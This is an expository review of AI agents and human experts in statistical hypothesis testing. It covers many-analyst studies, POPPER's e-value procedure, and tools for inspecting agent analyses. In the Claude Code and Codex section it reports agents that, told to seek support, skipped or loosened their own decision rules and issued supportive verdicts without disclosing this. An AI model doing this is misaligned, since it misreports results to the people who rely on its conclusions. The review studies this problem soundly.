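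A rule that ignored very small effects would have removed much of the disagreement. *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes* (Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele, 2023) reports that 90% of the teams' standardized estimates lay between −0.037 and 0.037. In these estimates, a one-unit increase in immigration went with a change in support of less than 4% of a standard deviation. With tens of thousands of respondents, even such small effects can be statistically significant. If the teams had agreed beforehand to ignore effects smaller than 0.04 in either direction, about nine in ten estimates would have led to the same verdict. Mathur and colleagues also consider the teams' conclusions closely aligned with statistical significance, a more generous reading than the figure of a third suggests. In their reply, Breznau and colleagues accepted that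 they should have paid more attention to effect sizes.

### Claude Code and Codex on the same question

Human teams choose their models and write their conclusions as part of the same process, so it is hard to tell which of the two a bias has affected. In a June 2026 experiment with AI agents, Alizadeh and colleagues tried to separate them by distinguishing a design layer from a verdict layer. The design layer covers the choice of measures, sample, model, standard errors and robustness checks. The verdict layer covers the rule that maps the estimates to a conclusion, and the honest reporting of what that rule produced. One of their example rules is to declare support if four of six estimates are negative and significant at p < 0.05. An agent can explore the design layer thoroughly and still be careless about the verdict.

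The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex, both since superseded by newer models. In each run, the agent had to finish writing a plan of up to 750 words before it could analyse anything. It then had to carry out the plan as written and choose one of three conclusions: support, lack of support or not testable. The instructions required the plan to specify items such as the countries and the sensitivity analyses, but not a decision rule.

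Given neutral instructions, Claude Code produced 1,058 estimates over 20 runs and Codex produced 359. Most of their confidence intervals included zero, as did most of the human teams' intervals. The researchers read each written conclusion and classified 2 of Claude Code's 20 and 3 of Codex's 20 as supporting the hypothesis.

They then ran each agent 20 more times, adding an instruction to explore alternative defensible approaches and select the results that "most closely align with the hypothesis".

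| | Claude Code, neutral | Claude Code, told to seek support | Codex, neutral | Codex, told to seek support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of estimates significant in the predicted direction | 18.7% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 24.7% |
| Supportive verdicts | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Plans with an explicit decision rule | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

With the instruction, Claude Code's supportive verdicts rose from 10% to 90%, but its estimates changed so little that the difference could be chance. Someone who checked only the estimates would therefore miss the instruction's large effect on the conclusions.

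An agent could reach a supportive verdict without changing the estimates much, because even neutral runs produced some supportive results. Claude Code fitted about 50 models in a typical neutral run, and nearly a fifth of the estimates, or about ten, were significant in the predicted direction. An agent can present those ten as the finding unless a rule requires most outcomes to agree.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change mainly to runs that left out a decision rule, rather than to runs that relaxed one. The number of Claude Code plans that stated no decision rule rose from 9 in the neutral runs to 12. At least 10 of those 12 runs ended in support, compared with 2 of the 9 neutral ones.

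When Claude Code was told to seek support, it wrote three more plans without a rule than in the neutral runs, but that cannot account for 16 more supportive verdicts. None of the 11 neutral runs with a rule in the plan ended in support, compared with at least 6 of the 8 support-seeking runs that had one. The larger change came when the agent wrote its conclusion. Ten neutral conclusions quoted a rule from the plan, but only two support-seeking ones did. A rule in the plan therefore did little to prevent a supportive verdict if the agent didn't apply it at the end.

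Three runs openly loosened a rule. One acknowledged that its conclusion depended on how it summarized the results, then used a lenient count instead of the non-significant test that its own main specification required. Another relaxed its threshold to include a p-value of 0.10. The third introduced a new rule after seeing its results and relied on 16 of its 18 main estimates pointing in the predicted direction. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the estimates came from overlapping data. With no true effect, at least 16 of 18 independent estimates would point in the predicted direction about 7 times in 10,000, but 18 estimates that always moved together would all do so half the time.

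Codex's runs show that lacking a rule does not by itself bias the verdict. None of its neutral plans had an explicit rule section, yet only 3 of 20 runs ended in support. When told to seek support, Codex stated rules slightly more often, but some of them were lenient. The number of runs that accepted a significant result for either stock or flow rose from one to five. Supportive verdicts rose from 3 to 5, which could easily be due to chance.

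Claude Code behaved this way partly because of an added instruction to select supportive results, although the rest of its brief prohibited tuning them. Alizadeh and colleagues do not interpret the change as deliberate deception. The motive makes little difference to someone who receives only the conclusion, because the conclusion need not mention the instruction.

The result also depends on people having classified the conclusions correctly. An automated text search in the paper's appendix attributed about 61% of Claude Code's models to runs that supported the hypothesis. The two runs hand-coded as supportive could not have contained that many, since no neutral run had more than 107 models. The appendix calls its automated labels approximations, and the hand-coded figures are probably better, but the mismatch shows how hard it can be to identify the verdict in a written report. The evidence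 also comes from one research question and one wording of the instruction, and only one of the two agents showed the effect.

### Why a stated belief mattered in one experiment and not another

When Alizadeh and colleagues gave the agents an anti-immigration belief instead of an instruction to seek support, the average estimate barely changed. Compared with the neutral runs, supportive verdicts rose from 2 to 5 of 20 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex.

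This is weak evidence that beliefs don't affect verdicts. The increase from 2 to 5 runs out of 20 is 15 percentage points, with an approximate 95% confidence interval from −8 to 38. With 20 runs per condition, the experiment could easily have missed a substantial effect.

Miao and colleagues found that agents who started from opposite beliefs about immigration reported opposing results from the same surveys. The two experiments differed in what they compared and in when agents chose their methods.

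| | Alizadeh and colleagues | Miao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs compared | Anti-immigration and none stated | Anti-immigration and pro-immigration |
| When the agent chose its methods | In a plan, before seeing any results | Over ten rounds, with earlier results in view |
| Models per run | Left to the agent | 100 |
| What the researchers compared | The average of all estimates, and the verdict | The one estimate the agent chose to report |

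The most important difference seems to be when the agents made their choices. The agents with opposite beliefs diverged only after they saw results, and an agent that writes its whole plan in advance hasn't seen any. Averaging a run's estimates would also hide any bias in choosing which one to report, and the gap should be larger between agents with opposite beliefs than between an agent with a belief and one without.

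The choice of agent and freedom over what to measure look like weaker explanations for the disagreement between the experiments. Miao and colleagues repeated their immigration experiment with Codex running GPT-5.4, and again with the quantity to estimate fixed in advance, and found similar gaps both times, so neither factor is probably the only cause. Nobody has yet run the same agents with the same beliefs and changed only whether they plan before or after seeing results.

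The evidence on human teams is similarly unsettled. Breznau and colleagues found no significant link between researchers' prior beliefs and their results, and suggest that submitting plans in advance may have limited any bias. Alizadeh and colleagues later reanalysed the same data and did find a link. Teams with anti-immigration views had an average estimate of −0.013, against −0.001 for neutral teams.

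Beliefs may affect verdicts more than these averages suggest. In the experiment with opposite beliefs, the agents' gap in effect size was smaller than the human researchers' gap, but their gap in test statistics was much larger (5.7 against 0.6). Most decision rules depend on the p-value, which is determined by the test statistic, so two agents could disagree only slightly about the size of an effect and still reach opposite verdicts.

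### Does this justify distrust of automated verdicts?

Experts have good reason to refuse a verdict given without the estimates behind it. Two sets of Claude Code runs produced the same spread of estimates, but one set had 2 supportive verdicts and the other had 18. An analyst who has the estimates can apply their own rule and check whether the conclusion follows.

The experiment cannot explain why experts dislike automated verdicts, because no experts were asked about them. The statisticians who disliked REX objected to how it did the analysis, which concerns the design layer. An expert could accept how a system applies its decision rule and still object to its choice of sample.

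It also does not show that people reach sounder verdicts. The human teams had no common rule for reaching a verdict, and their conclusions followed only loosely from their tests. Nobody told them to look for support, so there is no human result to compare with Claude Code's jump from 2 to 18. With neutral instructions, both agents mostly concluded that the evidence did not support the hypothesis, and most human teams concluded the same. To justify rejecting every automated verdict, an expert would need evidence that agents go wrong under ordinary instructions, which these runs do not provide.

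The results are a stronger reason to distrust unstated rules than to distrust automation. Once someone has fixed a four-of-six rule, a few lines of ordinary code can do the counting and return the same verdict whatever the user hoped to find. A person or a language model that writes the conclusion afterwards has more freedom to depart from the rule. But that freedom is sometimes useful. If the clinic's ten readings came from five patients, the code would still count the invalid p-values, and an analyst who had learned this from the nurse would have good reason to overrule it.

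## Whether expert control makes analyses more accurate

Analysts improve accuracy when they overrule a decision rule that treats ten blood-pressure readings from five patients as independent, but reduce it when they overrule the rule because they dislike the answer. They may sincerely regard both as professional judgment. Surveys of how much control people want cannot distinguish these cases. Distinguishing them requires comparing results with and without human control, and most research of this kind is about forecasting rather than statistical testing.

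### Adjusting an imperfect forecast

Statistical formulas have outperformed human forecasters in many fields, from medical diagnosis to predicting which prisoners will reoffend, yet many professionals do not use them. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm that people know to be imperfect, even when it makes smaller errors than a person would.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to predict how real high-school students had ranked on a mathematics test, using nine facts about each student. Participants earned more if their forecasts were accurate. They could choose to use a statistical model's forecasts, which they knew missed by 17.5 percentile points on average. The share who chose the model was 32% when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged and 76% when they could adjust each one by up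 to 10 points.

A second experiment, with 816 people, varied how far participants could move the model's forecasts. When they could change nothing, 47% chose the model. The share was 71% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 points, 71% with a limit of 5 points and 68% with a limit of 2, so people wanted some control but cared little how much.

In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who could adjust a model's forecasts were more accurate, but mainly because more of them used the model. Earlier research cited in their paper found that people's adjustments often make an algorithm's forecasts worse.

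In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025), 280 people predicted hourly bicycle rentals. About 51% of those offered a fixed model chose to use it, compared with 74% of those offered one they could adjust by up to 50 bicycles. Showing some participants charts of how the model used each variable made no significant difference to their choice. Most departures from the model's predictions increased the error. Of the roughly 165 people who could see and change those predictions, 67 (about 40%) were more accurate than the model over 20 forecasts, as was one person who had not seen them. Small random changes to the predictions could improve on the model about as often.

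If people respond to data analysis as they do to forecasting, a system that asks an analyst to approve each step could make the analyst more willing to accept its output, whether or not it is right, even if the analyst can change very little.

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm's advice less than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

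That last result is evidence against deferring to experts, but it does not apply directly to choosing a statistical test. In the two forecasting studies where people could adjust a model, they had the same variables as the model and no other facts to justify departing from it, whereas an analyst who has talked to the clinic's nurse does have such a fact.

### Researchers' views and their estimates

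Control over an analysis could also let an expert's opinions influence the result. Before the human teams in the immigration study began their analysis, their members said whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, compared these answers with 1,253 estimates from 71 of the teams. Each estimate is the change in the probability that a person supports government social programmes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point.

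| Team's view of immigration | Teams | Average estimate | Average score from other researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | 31 | 0.014 | −0.33 |
| Moderate | 31 | −0.008 | 0.35 |
| Against | 9 | −0.019 | 0.03 |

The scores come from other participants, who rated each team's methods without seeing its results. Moderate teams scored best, though this may be because the raters preferred conventional methods.

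The raw gap between teams for and against immigration is 3.3 percentage points of support. After adjusting for the teams' disciplines, experience and size, Borjas and Breznau put it at 8.5 points, with an approximate 95% confidence interval from 2 to 15. Most of the increase came from adjusting for discipline. The argument for adjusting is that sociologists and economists learn different methods and may hold different views, so the fairest comparison is between teams with similar training.

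Borjas and Breznau trace 68% of the adjusted gap to five choices:

- whether to combine the survey questions into one outcome
- whether to measure the stock or the flow of immigrants
- whether to use a model that allows for differences between countries and years
- whether to include every country
- whether to include the 2016 survey

They calculated the average estimate for each combination of choices, then checked which combinations each group of teams had used. Only teams against immigration used the combinations with the lowest averages. This method may overstate how much the choices affected the results. If only one team used a combination, the average is that team's own result, so its choices seem to explain the result completely.

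The larger gap is in dispute. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) reproduce the numbers but argue that a coding error effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams, all of which contradicted the hypothesis. The blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* explains that each of these teams was alone in its disciplinary category. A model that gives every category its own baseline can't use a category with one team to estimate the effect of ideology. When Auspurg and Brüderl recoded the disciplines, the effect was no longer significant. In their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau deny that there was a coding error and stand by their conclusions.

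Borjas and Breznau found an effect with a p-value below 0.10 in 88% of 883 models, while their critics found no significant effect in 81 of 84. Both shares depend on which models were chosen, so neither settles whether the effect is real. The original paper also describes its evidence as exploratory, and only nine teams opposed immigration. The paper is therefore weak evidence that experts' politics distort their analyses by much. Replacing the experts with AI agents would not remove the risk, since agents assigned opposite beliefs also reported opposing results.

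### POPPER, an automated verdict with limited false positives

Automated conclusions are easiest to defend when the system fixes its decision rule in advance and limits how often that rule is wrong. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, POPPER, which tries to refute the null hypothesis by testing its consequences one at a time.

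One of its hypotheses was that a gene called ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, a signalling protein in the immune system. The procedure has five steps:

1. A design agent proposes something that should be true if the gene has no effect, such as that rare variants of the gene are unrelated to immune traits. It sees the names and descriptions of the available tables and columns but not the data, so it cannot pick a test because the data favour it.
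2. A second language model scores how strongly the main null hypothesis implies the proposed one. The system discards weak proposals.
3. An execution agent writes and runs the analysis and returns a p-value.
4. The system converts the p-value into an e-value, a measure of evidence against the null hypothesis, and multiplies it by the e-values from earlier tests.
5. If the product reaches 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable chance of a false positive, the verdict is "supported". Otherwise the system designs another test until it runs out of attempts.

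Huang and colleagues set α at 0.1, so the product had to reach 1/α, or 10. The conversion formula is e = κ × p^(κ − 1), where κ is between 0 and 1. The published figures imply κ = 0.5, which gives e = 0.5/√p. The ZAP70 tests went as follows:

| Test | p-value | e-value | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical interactions between proteins | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gene activity across tissues | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.67 |
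| Variants that affect the gene's activity | None (test failed) | – | – |
| Rare variants and immune traits | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.78 |

The last product is about half of 2.67 × 23.1, apparently because the system counted the failed test as 0.5. The product exceeds 10 with or without that factor, so the verdict was "supported".

The limit on false positives works like a limit on winnings in a fair game. If the null hypothesis is true and the p-values are valid, an e-value averages at most 1. A gambler who starts with $1 and stakes everything on fair bets also has $1 on average, no matter when they stop. If more than one gambler in ten finished with at least $10, the average would exceed $1. By the same reasoning, no more than 10% of false hypotheses can reach a product of 10.

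Ordinary p-values give no such protection to someone who keeps testing until the result looks good. When Huang and colleagues replaced the e-values with Fisher's method, a standard way of combining p-values, the system wrongly supported 17% to 31% of false hypotheses. With e-values, it wrongly supported 8% to 10% of false hypotheses and detected 58% to 64% of true ones.

The protection makes each test harder to pass. A single test needs a p-value of 0.0025 to reach the threshold of 10. The clinic's p-value of 0.04 converts to only 2.5, so POPPER would require more evidence.

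### What POPPER's guarantee depends on

The mathematics holds only if each test is a real consequence of the main null hypothesis. In one failure, the design agent proposed testing whether variants near the gene RAB39A affect immune traits related to interleukin-2. The execution agent instead examined what affects the gene's activity in one type of white blood cell, and returned a tiny p-value that was irrelevant to interleukin-2. When Huang and colleagues removed the relevance check, false positives rose to 30–34% on the two genetic benchmarks.

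Each e-value must also be valid given the data already used. Tests of the clinic's six outcomes on the same patients would not meet this condition, because one chance difference between the groups can affect several outcomes. Multiplying the e-values would count that difference more than once. In an extreme case, ten tests that always agreed would give false support about 16% of the time instead of at most 10%.

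The guarantee also assumes that the agents' training was independent of the data. This is hard to verify for a language model that may have been trained on published research that used the same public datasets.

The error rate also depends on the model. With Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model from 2024, the same procedure wrongly supported 78% of false hypotheses on one genetic benchmark. The main results used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is also several generations old, and current models should make fewer such mistakes. But a better model could still miss the clinic's repeated readings, and the e-values would then be calculated from invalid p-values.

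The benchmark would not reveal the mistake of treating readings from the same patient as independent. Huang and colleagues created false hypotheses by shuffling columns of real data, which also breaks the link between those readings. A test that makes this mistake can therefore perform well on the shuffled data and badly on the original.

Even if a system wrongly supports no more than 10% of false hypotheses, most of the hypotheses it supports can be false. Suppose 50 of 1,000 hypotheses are true and the system detects 60% of those. It will support 30 true hypotheses and up to 95 false ones. Huang and colleagues warn against treating POPPER's results as established discoveries, and suggest stricter thresholds when testing many hypotheses.

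### POPPER against nine specialists

Huang and colleagues also gave 18 genetic hypotheses, half of them true and half false, to nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians who had or were pursuing doctorates. Each person analysed two hypotheses and could use language models for help with code and statistics, but not to ask about the hypothesis. POPPER's rates of false positives and correct detections were close to theirs, with no significant difference. It finished 9.7 times faster and ran 2.5 times as many statistical tests.

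The speed advantage is convincing, but the accuracy comparison is weak. A method that wrongly supports a quarter of false hypotheses would still get all nine right about 8% of the time, so nine cases are too few to show that two methods are equally reliable. Two of the nine participants rated themselves beginners at hypothesis testing, and two rated themselves intermediate.

Participants also had to base their conclusions only on the supplied data. This rule makes the contest fair but excludes what an expert might learn by asking how the data were collected. No one tested a specialist working with POPPER, and such a specialist might have rejected the RAB39A analysis.

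### Experts and novices with the same agent

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (October 2026), Ma, Koedinger and colleagues observed 20 professionals at a large technology company directing a coding agent that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The participants included data scientists, designers, product managers and software engineers. The researchers classified eight as experts and twelve as novices, based on their answers about their data-science skills and experience. Everyone had 30 minutes to build a model with the agent that predicts which employees will leave.

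As the instructions stated, the dataset did not record who had left, so participants had to construct a substitute. When the agent constructed one on its own, it caused label leakage, where the information used to make a prediction already contains the answer. For example, it might label people who work late and attend few meetings as leavers, then predict that label from their hours and meetings. The model looks almost perfectly accurate because it has recovered the agent's own rule, but analysts learn nothing from it about who leaves.

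| Measure | What it covers | People scored | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Recommended method, working code, example results, plans for real use | 20 | Novices about 15 points higher |
| Validity | Handling of the missing label, a reasonable substitute, and no leakage from the label or the test data | 17 | Experts 59%, novices 50% |
| Understanding | Five questions about the data and the participant's own model | 18 | Experts 51%, novices 22% |

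The difference in validity is small enough to be due to chance. The measure also excluded items that did not apply, so someone who never got as far as training a model could not lose points for label leakage.

The difference in understanding is larger, but experts varied widely, and three of the eight scored zero. One expert handed the work to three subagents and ran out of time before reviewing the result. Across the whole group, people who kept more of the decisions understood their analysis better (rank correlation 0.73) but completed less of it (−0.59).

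Expertise offered limited protection against label leakage. Of the 15 notebooks with a trained model, 11 had the error, and nobody who produced those 11 noticed it. Experts produced six of the 15 notebooks, and four of those six had the error. Only two participants noticed or deliberately avoided the problem, and both were expert data scientists.

Ma and colleagues present these results as hypotheses to test in larger studies. The time limit probably made careful work harder, since the company had originally given job applicants several days for the task. Participants also chose how to use the agent, so the study cannot show that closer control caused better understanding.

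### When suggestions replace judgment

People may believe they are supervising an analysis when they are mostly accepting it. In the attrition study, seven of the 12 novices kept less control over AI during the task than they said they usually did, and none kept more. The unfamiliar task may explain some of this gap. Participants who were more comfortable delegating to AI were more confident in their results (rank correlation 0.68), but their work was no more complete or valid.

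Reading the output did not make up for a lack of knowledge. One designer kept reading the agent's work despite admitting that they did not understand it and could not spot problems. Their notebook scored 38% for validity.

Experienced analysts can also stop thinking about suggestions, even when they are free to refuse every one. The Wizard-of-Oz participant who felt like a "clicking machine" is an example, although that remark does not show that the analysis suffered.

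Seeing a suggestion first can also limit what an analyst considers. In the first student forecasting experiment, people who saw the model's forecasts and could change them freely ended up 8 points away from them on average, compared with 19 points for people who forecast without seeing them. Staying close to the model helped because the model was good. In the attrition study, the agent's default approach was wrong, and staying close to it led people into label leakage. One of the two data scientists who recognised that problem still felt drawn towards the AI's output and away from their own original ideas.

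### Which errors experts catch

Experts have the clearest advantage when spotting an error requires knowing facts about the study, such as what a column measures or whether two readings came from one person. They can also catch a flawed method, but not reliably, as the missed label leakage shows.

Ma and colleagues tested this without an agent by asking participants to review a flawed analysis of software use. About 70% noticed that the analysis excluded people who had not adopted the software. Nobody noticed that the text discussed what a negative relationship would mean even though the correlations were around −0.005, practically zero. Catching that error required comparing the text with the numbers, and a program could prompt that check or do part of it.

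Expert control can introduce errors when people change a good forecast without extra information or keep testing until they get a result they like. A fixed rule such as POPPER's prevents them from choosing a convenient moment to stop, provided the p-values are valid. The dispute over the immigration teams is unresolved, so it is still uncertain how often experts' political views also introduce errors.

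No study described here measured how often expert analysts correct an agent's statistical mistakes and how often they spoil a sound analysis. Tea's developers judged its choice of tests by its agreement with experts, but agreement cannot measure either rate because the experts may be wrong. A better experiment would use data with a known effect and include a fact, like the nurse's, that is available only to those who ask for it. Researchers could then compare the agent's own conclusion with those of experts who approve each step and experts who review only the finished analysis.

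## Tools for inspecting and changing an AI agent's analysis

If an expert learns that ten readings came from five patients, they must find the step that treated them as ten independent readings before they can correct the analysis. A finished report may not mention that step, and the code may be too long to read in full. Several research groups have therefore built tools that let a person follow an analysis and change one part without starting again.

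Earlier research looked at how people check an analysis after it is finished. *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2024) described 22 analysts who reviewed an AI's work by following its procedure and examining the data, which was mentally demanding. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, argue that this kind of review comes too late for agents that take many steps, because by then an early mistake has affected everything built on it.

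### Five designs

GuidedStats, the oldest of the five tools compared here, contains no AI agent. *Guided Statistical Workflows with Interactive Explanations and Assumption Checking* (Zhang, Perer and Epperson, 2024) describes how it leads the user through a fixed series of steps inside a computational notebook. *Flowco* (Freund, Berger and colleagues, 2025) displays the analysis as a graph, with boxes for steps and arrows showing which results feed into which. A language model writes the code for each box. PISTA, by Sabouri and colleagues, is an agent that works inside Microsoft Excel and pauses as it goes.

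The other two tools help people question an agent's work. *MUSE* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) adds a second agent that monitors the first and passes it the user's corrections. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) shows analyses that the agent could have run instead.

| Tool | What the person sees | What the person can change | What runs again |
|---|---|---|---|
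| GuidedStats | Each step of a t-test or regression, with plots, assumption checks and explanations | The inputs at any step, or the dataset | All later steps, with the new inputs |
| Flowco | A graph of steps, each with a description, requirements and code | Any step or connection | Later steps, after a language model has revised them |
| PISTA | Each change to the spreadsheet, with its formula and the cells involved | The current step or an earlier one | Later steps that depend on the change, in a new branch beside the original |
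| MUSE | A running summary of the first agent's work, with warnings | Any step, through an instruction to the first agent | The first agent carries out the repair |
| Agentic Path Maps | Several finished analyses side by side | Nothing, in the version tested | Nothing |

The differences in the last column affect how a user should interpret a changed result. GuidedStats repeats the same procedure with new inputs, so any difference comes from the user's edit. In Flowco and PISTA, a language model regenerates the later steps, so a request for a different test could also change how a later step rounds or filters the data. Freund and colleagues instruct the model to make the smallest changes it can. Flowco users can also lock a step, in which case the model checks that the step still fits the rest of the analysis but doesn't change it. PISTA keeps the original sequence of steps so that users can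 compare the two versions, but the comparison combines the effects of the requested change and any other changes the model made.

### Changing the test in GuidedStats

Suppose the clinic analyses its small trial, with 10 exercise patients and 40 others, in GuidedStats. The t-test workflow has nine steps. The analyst chooses blood pressure as the outcome, checks for outliers, chooses the two groups, checks that they have similar scatter and that each is normally distributed, sets the test options and reads the result. If the analyst leaves the equal-variances option on, GuidedStats runs Student's test and reports a p-value of 0.045.

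The analyst then returns to the equal-variance check, which plots both groups and shows the result of Levene's test. These groups would probably fail that test. When the analyst turns off the equal-variance option, GuidedStats replaces Student's t-test with Welch's and reruns the later steps. The p-value becomes 0.23, which reverses the conclusion, and the analyst knows that this one setting caused the change.

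GuidedStats would not prompt the analyst to check whether anyone had been measured twice. Zhang and colleagues deliberately leave out assumptions, such as independence, that can't be tested from the data alone, because checking them requires knowing how the data were collected. An analyst who learns of the repeated readings from the nurse can average them in the notebook and load the new table, and GuidedStats then repeats the analysis up to the current step. But the tool also makes it easy to keep changing settings until the p-value falls below 0.05.

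Zhang and colleagues illustrate GuidedStats with two imagined novices and report no study with real users. One of the novices compares the fuel economy of American and European cars. Levene's test gives no sign of unequal variance, so the novice accepts the suggested setting and gets a t of −8.9 and a p-value close to zero. The novice correctly rejects the hypothesis of no difference, and then "concludes that there is no difference". This is presumably a slip in the paper's wording, but it illustrates how an analysis can pass every check in the workflow and still end with the wrong conclusion, because none of the checks covers the conclusion itself.

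### Unstated choices in Flowco

Freund and colleagues show how a user can find a decision that nobody made explicitly. A researcher asks Flowco to estimate the average beak length of a finch species by bootstrapping, but does not say how many repeated samples to draw. The researcher later adds a check in plain English that there should be at least 5,000. Flowco turns the check into code and reports that the analysis used only 1,000. When the researcher presses a button to fix the problem, Flowco corrects the step and reruns everything that depends on it.

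Flowco can suggest checks, but in this case the researcher had to think of the right one. The choice of statistical test in the same example is more important but gets less attention. When the researcher asks in a chat window whether beak length differs between two species, the language model picks a Kruskal–Wallis test, which is rank-based, and reports a p-value of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴⁷. The test never becomes a box in the graph, so a colleague who later inspected the graph would not find it. Freund and colleagues acknowledge that Flowco does not yet check whether a statistical method suits the data or the question.

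Twelve students tried Flowco for about 15 minutes each, with no other tool for comparison. All produced an analysis, and eight said they would consider using Flowco in future. Three trusted its code more than code directly from a language model such as ChatGPT. One of them explained that Flowco checks its outputs, for instance that they have the right type. Those checks can catch a step that returns text instead of a number, but they would accept a valid-looking p-value from the wrong test.

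### PISTA and the feeling of control

Eight people who tried an early version of PISTA complained that it sometimes paused too often, which was tiresome, and sometimes too rarely, which left too much to check at once. The finished version pauses when the agent changes data or formulas, or makes a decision that affects later steps, and it groups the smaller operations behind that change into a single step. This lies between L2 and L3 on Wang and colleagues' scale, because the agent makes a change before the user has approved it but then waits. PISTA also begins with an editable list of decisions the user may want to make, such as how to treat missing values.

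Sabouri and colleagues compared PISTA with a version of the same agent without these features, which edited the spreadsheet directly and then summarised what it had done. Twelve graduate students and four finance professionals each did two tasks, one with each version. The tasks involved formulas and data cleaning, such as looking up prices and removing duplicates, but not hypothesis testing.

Participants felt significantly more in control with PISTA than with the stripped-down version, and 12 of the 16 felt more ownership of the result. They also seemed to understand the work better. When they explained what the agent had done and why, they made an average of 4.4 relevant points with PISTA and 2.9 without it. Their requests to the agent were shorter with PISTA, at about 13 words instead of 28. They also made fewer requests, although the paper gives two different averages for PISTA, 2.19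 and 3.18, compared with 4.00 for the stripped-down version.

The results for accuracy were much weaker. Participants met 53% of the task requirements with PISTA and 50% without it. They found an average of 2.12 problems per session with PISTA and 1.75 without it, but Sabouri and colleagues report no significance test for this difference. The count also includes problems PISTA pointed out, so it does not measure how much better people became at spotting errors themselves.

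Sabouri and colleagues conclude that participants caught errors they would have missed if they had reviewed only the finished spreadsheet. Some participants' comments support this, including one who said the correct output would have been zero if they hadn't gone back to look at a discrepancy. But the numbers are too small and uncertain to show that this is true in general. Another participant trusted PISTA more and so "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" when checking. That extra trust could do harm, because about half of the requirements were still unmet.

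### MUSE and its warnings

MUSE lets the first agent keep working. It turns the agent's log into summaries at five levels of detail, from a title to the code, and attaches warnings to suspicious steps. In Chen and colleagues' example, a sales manager wants to forecast demand, and the agent deletes every row with a missing value, including early sales records that might still be useful. MUSE explains the problem and offers three repairs, such as keeping rows with a partial history. Once the manager picks one, MUSE writes the detailed instruction for the first agent. It can also recalculate a reported number with separate code, without changing the analysis.

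Chen and colleagues divided 15 people into three groups of five and gave each person two prediction tasks. One group saw the agent's raw log. The second used a design based on an earlier tool called DiLLS, with layered summaries and the same kind of warnings as in MUSE, but had to work out the repairs themselves. The third group used MUSE. The confidence figures below are matched to the groups on the assumption that the paper lists its three averages in the same order as its groups.

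| | Raw log | Summaries and warnings | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed correctly | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average time per task | 26 minutes | 19 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Average confidence in the results | 4.2 | 2.6 | 5.8 |
| Average number of warnings fixed | No warnings shown | 0.8 | 2.8 |

MUSE users fixed significantly more warnings than the group that had to work out its own repairs, but they completed no more tasks, and the difference in time could easily be due to chance. MUSE warns about suspicious patterns that its developers listed in advance, and a warning does not always mean there is an error. The number of warnings fixed therefore does not show how many repairs improved the analysis.

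Confidence did not reliably indicate success. The group with summaries and warnings was the least confident but did as well as the MUSE group. The group with the raw log was more confident and failed half of its tasks. Groups of five are too small to estimate these differences precisely, but developers still cannot treat higher confidence as evidence of better work.

MUSE users were most likely to act on warnings with an obvious repair. They asked for seven revisions in response to warnings about method, such as a warning that the agent had evaluated a model on only one split of the data. Warnings about what the data meant led to two revisions and one question, although unverified assumptions about the structure of the data were the most common type of mistake (56%). Knowledge of the study that produced the data matters most for warnings about meaning, so a specialist in the subject might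 have responded to more of them, but the MUSE study did not test this.

### Showing the analyses an agent did not run

When analysts see nothing wrong with an analysis because they can't think of an alternative, inspecting each step does not help them. Agentic Path Maps address this problem by showing several defensible analyses side by side in a specification curve, the display used in multiverse analysis. Analysts can click on a choice to see the reasons for it and select an analysis to see its code.

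Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues registered their hypotheses, then tested the display on 48 novice analysts. They looked for people who knew some statistics but could not have built a multiverse analysis themselves. Each participant considered two questions, one about extramarital affairs and one about fights between monkeys. For one question, they saw only the analysis with the highest or lowest result of nine. For the other, they saw either three analyses or all nine.

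Participants gave their best guess before and after seeing the results. The researchers then calculated how far the guess had moved towards an extreme result:

weight of advice = (final guess − first guess) / (displayed result − first guess)

If someone expects exercise to lower blood pressure by 2 points, sees an estimate of 10 and settles on 6, the weight they gave the estimate is (6 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the estimate, and 1 means adopting it completely.

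Participants who saw several analyses gave extreme results about 0.28 less weight, a large effect by the standards of psychology (0.63 in standardised units). Their final guesses probably also ended closer to the middle of the nine results, but the range of values they considered plausible hardly widened. They spent over two minutes longer on the results and found the task more mentally demanding. Showing nine analyses instead of three had no clear further effect.

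The study measured how much people relied on a result. It cannot show whether they found more errors, because every analysis they saw was defensible. The single analysis was always an extreme one, and an agent that happened to report a middling result would have misled people less. The researchers departed from their registered plan by excluding some outlying weights. Human experts specified the alternative analyses, so the study did not test whether an agent would think of the right ones.

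The novices rarely thought of alternatives themselves. When the researchers asked what they would try next, six named a specific variable or model, and another ten said only that they would change the variables or the model. Experts would presumably think of more, so the display might help them less. The display also doesn't stop anyone from choosing a convenient answer, and one participant said they had picked the analysis that best matched their beliefs.

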